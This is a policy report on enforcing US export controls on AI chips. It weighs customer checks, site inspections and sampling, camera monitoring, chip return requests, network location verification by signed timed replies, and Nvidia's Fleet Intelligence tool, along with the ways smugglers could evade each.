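In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* recounts the report, which relied on two people with direct knowledge. The trackers went only into selected shipments already under investigation. Reuters could not establish how many there were or which agencies took part, though it named BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations as possibilities.

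Dell said it was unaware of any trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Super Micro and AMD declined to comment. The government needs a warrant or the company's consent to place a tracker in a shipment, and with a warrant it does not have to tell the company.

A tracker works even when every document is false. If someone put one in the Malaysian consignment, it might show the crates leaving the freight company's depot for the airport and reappearing in Hong Kong. Investigators could then stop the next shipment, or wait to see who collected this one. But smugglers who repack the servers will leave behind any tracker hidden in the packaging, and one inside a server may run out of power or lose its signal. Even a working tracker reveals little about who is using the servers.

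More importantly, someone has to suspect the shipment before putting a tracker in it. Trackers help build a case against a known suspect, but they do not replace the checks that would have picked out this reseller among thousands of ordinary ones.

### How a better-prepared buyer gets through

Avellar and Grunewald rated their methods against opponents more capable than the invented reseller, including state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell firms and professional brokers. A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced opponent can defeat the method when it is used alone. "Medium" means that the method gives real assurance but a sophisticated opponent can get around it. They did not rate bank checks or secret trackers. The ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them. Investigators could do so by placing fake orders with known faults and counting how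 many sellers noticed.

| Method | Rating | What it could catch in the invented order | How a better-prepared buyer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough KYC checks | Medium | The owner in Shenzhen; a data centre with too little power | Buys an established company through a local owner with no visible Chinese links |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | A seller that never asked about owners or power | Gives the seller complete but false answers, which the auditor finds in good order |
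| Comparing the order with the customer's business | Low | A start-up with no customers to serve | Uses a company that really does rent out compute |
| Matching export documents | Low | The odd delivery address and the 80 missing servers | Forges the warehouse record, or sends the servers on after an honest delivery |

Forgery works because auditors get most documents from the people under suspicion. A reseller can forge a waybill before giving it to an auditor, so a copy obtained directly from the airline is much better evidence. A power contract is also much better evidence if the electricity company confirms it. Export filings would help too, but they are confidential, so BIS would have to give outside auditors access to them.

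A well-built front company is harder to detect because its papers can be genuine. Suppose the organisers buy a Malaysian hosting firm founded in 2015, with five megawatts of power and real tenants. They lend it money months before the order, and it pays from its own account. Every document in the file is then true except the firm's promise about what will happen to the servers.

Such a front is expensive, but the profits may cover it. If smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, as Epoch AI thinks, a $70 million order brings in an extra $35 million to $70 million. At the much smaller mark-ups that others reported in 2024, the profit from a single order might not cover a front on this scale. Checks that a determined buyer can beat are still useful if they force the buyer to acquire a real data centre, because that makes each scheme more expensive and leaves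 more people who can talk to investigators.

### Automated document review

Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the document review, and they propose an online BIS platform where companies would upload the documents. Software can compare every server on every invoice with the delivery records, which reduces the need to rely on a sample of ten. It can also flag a large customer for whom no seller has filed a KYC report.

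Comparing different sellers' files would help more. Suppose three server builders each sell 100 servers for the Johor data centre. Each order needs one megawatt and the building has 1.2, so each seller is satisfied. Only someone with all three files would see that the orders together need three megawatts.

Automated checks do little to catch false documents that are consistent with one another. Forgers can use the same language models to produce matching invoices, waybills and receipts, so the small contradictions that used to expose forgeries may become rarer. The software still needs some facts from outside the file, such as tracking data from the carrier.

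The software also creates work for people. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders a year are diversions, and that the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest orders. It would produce 585 alerts a year, only 90 of them for actual diversions. BIS staff, or auditors working for them, would have to investigate all 585, and the honest buyers it flagged would wait longer for their servers.

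## Inspecting chips after delivery

A convincing front company can pass every check before a sale, so someone has to check the chips again after delivery. Suppose the server builder accepted the invented Malaysian order and delivered all 200 servers, with their 1,600 chips, to Johor. Six months later, an inspector wants to know whether the servers and chips are still there.

Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways to inspect chips after delivery. They rate each one on the same effectiveness scale as the paperwork checks, and these ratings are also untested judgements.

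| Method | What a pass shows | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | The chips that the inspector tested were there that day | High | High |
| Fixed cameras | Machines stand in the racks and nobody has moved them | Medium | Mostly during installation |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Machines with the right labels were on camera at the time | Medium | Moderate |
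| Return request | The owner could produce a particular chip within a day or two | High | Moderate |

None of the four methods identifies who is using the chips. An inspector could confirm that every server is in Johor and running without learning that a company in Shanghai rents them.

### Visiting the site

Before the visit, the owner sends the inspector the export licence, the end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the delivery records, and names the staff who will guide the inspector. The names matter because one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

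At the data centre, the inspector counts the servers, picks some at random and compares their serial numbers with the list. The inspector also checks that the machines work, looks for labels that someone has moved, and takes photographs stamped with the time and place. A report then goes to BIS.

An inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site, and BIS often cannot say. Licence applications and export filings record what sellers have shipped to a customer over the years, not what the customer holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must keep them and report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small for the servers its owner has bought.

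Site visits are expensive because a trained person has to travel to each one. They are also the most intrusive method, since outsiders walk through halls that may contain other customers' machines. US officials usually need the host country's consent as well.

### Testing the chip instead of its label

Anyone can move a serial-number sticker to another machine, and prosecutors say the conspirators in the Super Micro case moved stickers onto replicas. Attestation is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty case cannot produce a signature, and a real chip with another chip's label produces one that reveals its true identity. The owner cannot reuse an old signature because the number is new each time.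 Developers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

A valid signature proves that the real chip signed the number, but not that the chip is in the room. A dishonest owner could forward the number over the internet to the chip in, say, Shenzhen and pass back the reply. To rule this out, the inspector should disconnect the server from the network and run the test from a separate laptop.

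Attestation takes longer than reading a label because someone has to switch the machine on, and a warehouse may lack a suitable power supply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest reading the labels first and then using attestation to confirm them. The inspector would still have to run attestation on some machines whose labels look right.

### How many chips to check

Testing all 1,600 chips would take too long, so the inspector takes a sample. If a share f of the chips is missing, a random check has a probability of 1 − f of finding its chip in place. The probability that all n checks do so is (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore:

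**P = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 10% of the chips are missing, 29 checks give 1 − 0.9^29, or just over 95%.

| Share missing | Checks needed for 95% | Chance that 29 checks find a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 5% | 59 | 77% |
| 1% | 299 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

When the share f is small, inspectors need roughly 3/f checks. This number hardly depends on fleet size, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

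The formula holds only if the inspector chooses chips at random. If the owner picks the racks, or the inspector takes those nearest the door, the percentages no longer apply. Missing chips also tend to be clustered, because smugglers divert whole servers and whole shipments. The eight chips in a server are usually all present or all missing, so testing all eight adds little to testing one. To get the full value of 29 checks, the inspector should test one chip in each of 29 servers. Missing chips can also be concentrated at one site. If one Malaysian buyer has sent everything to China, 299 checks at another buyer's data centre will not reveal it.

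The formula also assumes a fleet so large that each check hardly changes the odds for the next. For a small fleet, the formula gives slightly more checks than the inspector needs, so this error is harmless.

Replicas are a much bigger problem, because the formula assumes that checking for a missing chip always reveals that it is gone. If a check reveals this only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. If the inspector reads only labels and every replica has the right one, d is zero and no number of checks will reveal a missing chip. If the inspector spots one replica in twenty, detecting that 10% of the chips are missing takes 598 checks instead of 29. A careful attestation test brings d close to one.

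### Cameras and video calls

Fixed cameras let an auditor watch a site without travelling there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material between inspections. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

Avellar and Grunewald propose monitoring AI chips with cameras that send an encrypted live feed to the auditor. Each camera would contain a cryptographic certificate so that the auditor could tell which device filmed the footage. Each would also be in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. The IAEA's own cameras are not on general sale, but Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates. They could not confirm that it also stamps its footage with a location.

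An owner could replace the camera feed with AI-generated video of a full data centre. To make this harder, the auditor can ask staff to do something unscripted on camera. Installing laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors also use, around the racks would force the owner to fake a second set of measurements at the same time.

Video footage cannot distinguish a server from a good replica, so cameras are most useful after an inspector has tested the machines in person. The footage can then show that nobody has moved them since, which keeps the results of an expensive visit valid for much longer. Most of the cost comes from installing the equipment and reviewing the footage. Tenants may object to a permanent camera near their machines.

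In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial numbers of a random sample. The employee can also hold up a code the auditor has just issued, which helps show that the video is live. A walkthrough takes a few hours of staff time and needs no permanent equipment. It suits sites without fixed cameras and cases where another check has raised doubts.

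In a video inspection, the auditor never touches the machines and sees only what an employee films. Asking the employee to run an attestation test on camera would help, but the auditor could not be sure that the server was offline. CSET judged video inspections less robust than checking a chip's location over the network.

### Calling chips in at random

Under the return-request proposal, BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random from a register of chips. The owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office by an established courier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff would check each chip and send it back. A late chip or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation or a visit. ChinaTalk's earlier *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* also proposed random checks that registered owners still had their chips.

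The short deadline makes it harder to fetch a chip from abroad, but it is least effective in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where Avellar and Grunewald would start. A smuggler could carry a chip in hand luggage on the flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, which takes about four hours, and then give it to FedEx in Malaysia. But the Chinese buyer would have to take a running server apart and hand over the right chip every time, and a smuggler who sold through several brokers may not know who has it.

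Embassy staff could also receive replicas. A loose chip cannot attest until someone connects it to a compatible server, so each office would need test equipment as well as secure storage and trained staff. In some Blackwell systems, two AI chips share a board with an ordinary processor, so the owner would have to send the whole board.

Avellar and Grunewald rate requests to return chips for inspection as highly effective, while CSET ranks these mail-in inspections below network checks. Loose chips are hard to test, and chips diverted to China could quickly be flown back for an inspection. Both points support CSET's ranking, at least in Southeast Asia.

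### Whether return requests are a light burden

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work data centres already do when chips break. Their evidence is *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It covers 448 A100 chips over 895 days and 608 H100 chips over 146 days. Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s in that time. That is six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years, or 0.45% a year. With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%.

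The argument that returns add little to normal replacements works for a country but not for a single owner. At Delta's rate, a country with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year. Detecting a 10% gap across the whole country takes 29 returns, which is a small addition, but detecting a 1% gap takes 299. An owner with 1,000 chips replaces only four or five a year, so checking that owner alone for a 10% gap would require more than six times as many removals as usual. A low failure rate weakens the argument because the returns are then a larger addition relative to normal replacements.

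Removing a working chip also differs from replacing a broken one. The whole server stops while a technician removes one chip, and any job running on the server must first finish or save its progress. On Delta, waiting for jobs to end, doing maintenance and rebooting a server could take up to 48 hours, the full time a return request would allow.

A better argument for returns is that they would cost owners little money. An owner who rents out chips at $3 per hour each loses about $1,150 if an eight-chip server is out of service for two days. Twenty-nine such returns would cost about $33,000, while 1,000 chips could earn roughly $26 million in a year. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS lend owners replacement chips, which would shorten the interruption. The burden is probably light for most owners, but the deadline may be unrealistic for busy clusters.

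### What BIS can inspect now

BIS already makes "end-use checks", either before it grants a licence or after shipment. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of all the checks. BIS had 12 such officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), though a bill summary on congress.wiki gives 11. Each officer therefore averaged around 140 checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a single officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

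For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, BIS requested $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request covers 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 and no long-term workforce plan.

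Fines are a poor measure of what inspections are worth, because an officer in Bangkok is more likely to produce leads about foreign firms that are hard to fine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would bring in enough fines to cover their cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That could be true of agents who build cases against American companies.

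The quality of the checks matters too. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. Staff from Commerce's trade-promotion agency make some of the checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had no good assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial. The Commercial Service offices that would receive returned chips belong to the same agency.

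BIS has some leverage over companies that avoid a check. It can put them on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to foreign parties that BIS has been unable to verify. Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee that BIS added 31 parties in China to the list in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time.

### Exporters and private auditors

Sellers could inspect their own customers, voluntarily or as a licence condition. Nvidia and the server builders know the hardware better than any outside inspector. But a seller that finds diversion loses a customer and may have to explain to prosecutors why it made the sale.

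The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore proposes using private auditors. Importers of certain products, including AI chips, would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that did not follow it. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and TÜV, and manufacturers could all apply for accreditation. BIS could require audits in its licences or waive the licence requirement for exports that an auditor monitors.

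Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month (840 a year) for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. Two million chips would then need almost as many visits a year as BIS now makes after shipment for all products worldwide. The estimate holds only if inspections reveal missing chips, but an auditor who counts the servers and tests a few could still overlook a small number of replica servers at a large site.

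The programme would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. This is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low if it has to cover travel, attestation tests and a report. Even if visits cost ten times as much, the audits would cost only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the programme and 6 to 14 people to run it, though these figures are very uncertain.

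The importer would hire the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An audit firm that reports diversion may lose the client, and one known for lenient audits may attract more clients. Clothing companies face a similar problem when they monitor factories. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing brand's in-house auditors produced better audits and recorded more violations. The brand had reason to look for violations because it was the factories' customer and had a reputation to protect. A chip seller has less reason to look for diversion by its own customers, so the finding supports inspections by BIS officers more than inspections by Nvidia.

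BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to importers at random and paying the auditors from a common fee. It could also send its own officers to repeat some visits. The threat of penalties alone is not enough, because an auditor can follow an approved plan exactly and still avoid looking closely at a suspicious rack.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Some writers see nuclear controls as a model for AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, compares tracking AI chips with restricting fissile material. But even a careful inspection system can fail. The IAEA's early inspectors mostly checked that declared sites matched their records, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was not in the declarations. The agency later began to plan its inspections around everything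 it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities.

Inspectors who visit only the data centres that buyers have declared could make the same mistake. They might find all 200 servers in Johor while another thousand, bought through resellers unknown to BIS, run in an undeclared building.

Each chip leaves a known factory with a serial number, whereas a country can produce nuclear material in secret. Inspectors can therefore start from the chips Nvidia has sold, choose some at random and ask where they are. Return requests work this way, while site visits usually start from an address. But Nvidia often does not know who owns a chip after a reseller has sold it. If the last known owner has closed down or cannot say where the chip went, investigators have a lead but no building to inspect. To find one, they would need other evidence, such as customs data, unexplained electricity use or a tip from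 someone who works there.

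## Measuring a chip's location over the network

Network location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel to limit where a chip could be. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, times the signed reply, and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. Inspectors take a server offline before testing it so that its owner cannot forward the test from, say, Johor to a chip in Shenzhen. In a network test the server stays online, but forwarding the message that far would delay the reply.

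Nobody has to travel to measure a chip's location over the network, and one computer can test thousands of chips. The result is much less precise than an inspector's visit, since it only places a chip within a region that may cover several countries, but that is often enough to show that the chip is not in China.

### From a signed reply to a distance

Engineers call the trusted computer a landmark server. A landmark in Singapore would test one of the Johor chips like this:

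1. The landmark generates a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. It checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
5. It converts the time into a maximum distance.

Without the signature, any computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip that had left the country.

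Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so the distance is at most half of what it could cover in the measured time:

**maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds**

If the reply reaches Singapore after 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km of the city. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms, however good the equipment. The rest of China is also out of range, because its nearest large territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away.

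Real replies take longer than this minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign. These delays make the circle larger than necessary, but they never exclude the chip's true position. Radio signals, however, travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a regulator would have to count 150 km per millisecond to allow for radio links. The 5 ms reply would then put the chip within 750 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 ms, so the conclusion still holds.

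The area within 500 km of Singapore includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the owner could move the servers from Malaysia to Indonesia without failing the test. A second landmark narrows the area somewhat. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 ms, the chip must also be within 400 km of that city, but the overlap still includes Singapore.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of such methods at about 10 to 1,000 km. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A signal covers 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond. To be precise to 32 km, the operator needs a landmark near the data centre and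 almost no other delay.

### Slow replies and missing ones

A slow reply does not show where the chip is. If the Singapore landmark gets a reply after 40 ms, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, which is consistent with both Johor and Shenzhen. A congested network, a roundabout cable route or a busy server might have caused the delay. The owner can also add delay on purpose but cannot make a signal travel faster, so an honest measurement can overstate the chip's distance but cannot understate it.

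The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is at its declared address but poor at locating a diverted chip. It could prove that a chip was in Shenzhen only if a nearby landmark, such as one in Hong Kong, received a very fast reply, and a smuggler has no reason to let the chip answer. In practice, landmarks near a diverted chip's declared address would stop receiving fast replies from it. The chip would keep working, because the measurement does not disable it.

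Investigators would have to follow up when chips fail to report. IAPS, as the institute is known, lists several patterns worth investigating, including chips that never report, chips that stop reporting and chips whose delay suddenly changes. Each has innocent explanations, such as storage, repair or a change in how a data centre connects to the internet. If 1% of a million chips failed to report for ordinary reasons, officials would have 10,000 to explain, several times the number of checks that BIS makes in a year. The chips would share servers and buildings, so officials would need fewer visits, but they would still have to decide which missing reports to investigate.

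In the alleged Super Micro scheme, Company-1 claimed to be keeping its servers in storage. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a failure to respond would not by itself have contradicted that claim. But servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars lose value quickly, so few honest buyers leave them switched off for long. If none of the servers had responded to checks within a few weeks of delivery, Super Micro would have had good reason to ask questions months before its August 2025 audit.

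### Why satellite positioning does not serve

Satellite positioning can locate a phone to within a few metres, while network measurement places a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. But satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centres, according to Transformer. More seriously, a satellite receiver works out its own position and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust a device held by the person being checked. Equipment costing as little as about $200 can feed a receiver false signals, according to IAPS.

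Locating a chip by nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi networks has a similar weakness, and typically requires an antenna on the chip. IAPS compares the three approaches:

| Approach | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 metres | Easy to falsify; poor reception indoors |
| Mobile masts, Wi-Fi or internet addresses | 50 to 500 metres | Depends on insecure public infrastructure |
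| Timed replies to landmark servers | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise; needs a network of secure landmarks |

IAPS thinks the two more precise approaches are probably good enough when a chip's owner is very worried about being caught, such as an international company under close supervision. Smugglers have too much to gain for officials to rely on these approaches alone.

### Cost and the prototype

Transformer, citing research at IAPS, reports that the necessary update to the chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs them, might cost less than $1 million. The network would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers near major data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

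The IAPS paper gives a lower figure, less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The two estimates are unlikely to describe the same network, because ten landmarks at $25,000 a year each would use up $1 million in four years and leave nothing for the firmware. The difference would make sense if the cheaper system only had to show that a chip is outside restricted countries. IAPS considers this probably worth doing as soon as possible, and distinguishes it from finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has unsolved problems. A few well-placed landmarks could do much of the narrower job in Southeast Asia.

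Even $12.5 million a year is small in this trade, since it would buy about 36 of the H200 servers in the Johor order. It also hardly rises with the number of chips, whereas the cost of inspections does. Grunewald estimates that private inspections would cost the same amount at five million chips. However, these figures cover only measuring, not the staff who would have to investigate chips that do not respond, and those staff could easily cost more.

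Developers have built a prototype with H100 chips. According to Transformer, it used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, which suggests that the operators of a real network could rent existing computers as landmarks. The demonstration showed that the parts work together, but not how well the system would work with a million chips or against an owner determined to cheat.

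A full system would take longer to build if the chips need new hardware, because changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the chips already contain the key they need. IAPS estimates that a software version could be ready in as little as six months.

### CSET's assessment

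In September 2026 CSET compared the ways of verifying location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found timed replies, which it calls ping-based location verification, and physical inspections the most feasible. It considered timed replies more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely and than inventory software, and more cost-effective than inspections in the long run, as more chips come into use. Timed replies are not the most accurate method, but an operator can repeat them every day without relying on the owner's word for the result.

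CSET prefers one central system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, which would avoid the conflict of interest a chip designer would have. CSET also wants a single organisation to record where each chip is supposed to be, even after resale. Landmark operators and inspectors both need this record.

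CSET recommends that regulators let each company choose its own method at first, rather than require this design immediately, so that industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one or keep letting companies choose. This is sensible given how little testing has been done, though smugglers would presumably favour the companies with the weakest method.

CSET expects location verification to help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But it finds significant shortcomings that limit the net value and that, in its view, have received too little attention.

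Avellar and Grunewald are more enthusiastic, rating the method highly effective and, unlike site visits or return requests, not invasive. They would use it as a continuous first check, followed by video calls or visits if something looked wrong. CSET's design is similar, so the disagreement is mostly about how well the first check would work against a capable opponent.

### How an opponent could defeat it

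Nobody can beat the speed of light, but the method also relies on secret keys, honest clocks and chips that are switched on.

The most damaging failure would be if someone extracted a chip's secret key. They could then use a computer near the landmark to answer for a chip that was far away. The signature would be valid and the response time short, so the landmark would record a pass. If every chip has its own key and each key is hard to extract, cheating for thousands of chips would be very expensive, but a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips at once would be much worse.

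Interference with timing is a risk mainly for operators who seek more precision than the physical limit allows. An operator might know that replies from a certain city usually take 40 ms, and treat a 30 ms reply as proof that a chip is closer. IAPS warns that private fibre links can be faster than the public internet, which would make that inference wrong. An operator who uses only the physical limit avoids this error but must accept a larger circle of possible locations.

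The landmarks are also a target. An intruder who controlled one could report false times, and so could a dishonest operator. Placing several landmarks under separate control makes this harder, because the intruder would have to corrupt every result used to locate a chip.

Some laboratories and government users keep their machines off the internet for security, so their chips cannot respond to location checks over the network. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that on-site audits could cover these data centres. Inspectors would then need a way to tell whether an owner has good reasons for staying offline or is using security as an excuse.

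IAPS thinks that moderately and highly advanced opponents could still manipulate timed replies, which seems to conflict with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating. The two views are easier to reconcile if the opponent has to deceive the system about thousands of chips rather than a few. IAPS expects that combining the measurements with a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents. That would apply to most brokers and shell companies, but some of the buyers who most worry American officials have links to the Chinese state.

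Like inspections, timed replies also cannot show who is using a chip.

### Recognising a chip by its physical fingerprint

If someone has extracted a chip's key, the chip's physical behaviour might still identify it. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturing leaves slight differences between GPUs of the same model, for example in how fast their individual units run, and software can measure them. In 2022, researchers on a project called DrawnApart used such differences to tell apart ordinary computers with the same graphics hardware, using only code in a web page.

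Officials would need far stronger evidence before relying on fingerprints to identify AI chips. If researchers compared 300 pairs of different chips without confusing any, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, one substitute chip in a hundred would pass as the original, and a search for an unknown chip in a register of a million would produce about 10,000 false matches. Heat, age and software updates may also change the measurements, and an owner who controls the server could tamper with them. For now, fingerprints look more promising for in-person inspections than for checks by a distant landmark server.

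### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to location verification in commercial use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The tool would estimate location from the delay in communicating with other servers, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but would not directly confirm the tracking function.

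In December 2025, Nvidia presented the product as an optional maintenance service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their chips, and did not mention smuggling. It released the service free to all customers in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). But some cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

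On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

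The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. The readings cover how hard the chips are working, their power use, temperature and errors, and how the customer has configured them. The customer sees the results grouped by site on a dashboard and can turn them into reports. The agent can only read this information and cannot change how the chips run. When BIS audits a customer, the customer can use the tool to prove which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times.

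Nvidia's system differs from the one CSET recommends in two ways. Nvidia, which also sells the chips, runs the service that collects the readings. And the customer installs and manages the agent, so a smuggler could leave it off the servers bound for China. Nvidia would then have to notice that those servers were missing from the readings and be willing to refuse the next order.

The tool is also weaker on older chips. Nvidia's installation guide limits attestation to Blackwell and newer generations. The agent runs on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but without attestation. An audit of these chips would depend on what the customer's server reports, with no signature from the chip. Both models feature in the Super Micro and Operation Gatekeeper cases, and most of the chips in an H200 data centre like the one in Johor will be in use for years. Since the prototype worked on H100s,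 the limit appears to be in Nvidia's software, not the hardware.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the computing power that King estimated chip companies sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than the tool covers. The new requirement should raise the number, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the models it covers or said what will happen to companies that refuse. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a front company that claimed to want the servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did, might fall outside it.

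Nvidia announced several other measures the same day. It will keep checking products at customers' sites and apply the November remote-access rule worldwide. It is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers. The board had already set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. A compliance officer who reported directly to the board could have been useful when Nvidia was deciding whether to keep supplying Megaspeed.

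### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act. In March, it objected to requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). In an earlier letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the SIA and others asked Congress to have NIST, the government's technical standards agency, evaluate the methods with industry before requiring anything.

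But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill who once designed chips as a scientist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately confirmed they could do what the bill asks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

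Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence on its own. Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would make a location tool a condition of sale for a class of foreign customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that checking a chip's location is infeasible.

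The SIA could still be partly right. Some of its members' chips may lack the features that Nvidia's have. A tool that works for customers who cooperate may also fail against those who do not, and nobody has published a serious test of that. "Untested" is therefore a better objection than "infeasible", and CSET's trial period would do much to answer it. The bill's sponsors concede in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof".

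Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that someone could easily route location signals through other computers or switch them off. Rerouting mostly fails against signed and timed replies, because every detour makes the reply slower. But he is right that signals can be switched off, so the method depends on somebody following up when a chip goes silent. Hoefer adds that location data would look the same whether a chip in Singapore served an American company or a buyer with links to China. He would rather have sellers vet customers better and watch resellers more closely. But a good front company can pass those checks, which is a reason to use them together with location data.

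### Security, privacy and foreign customers' trust

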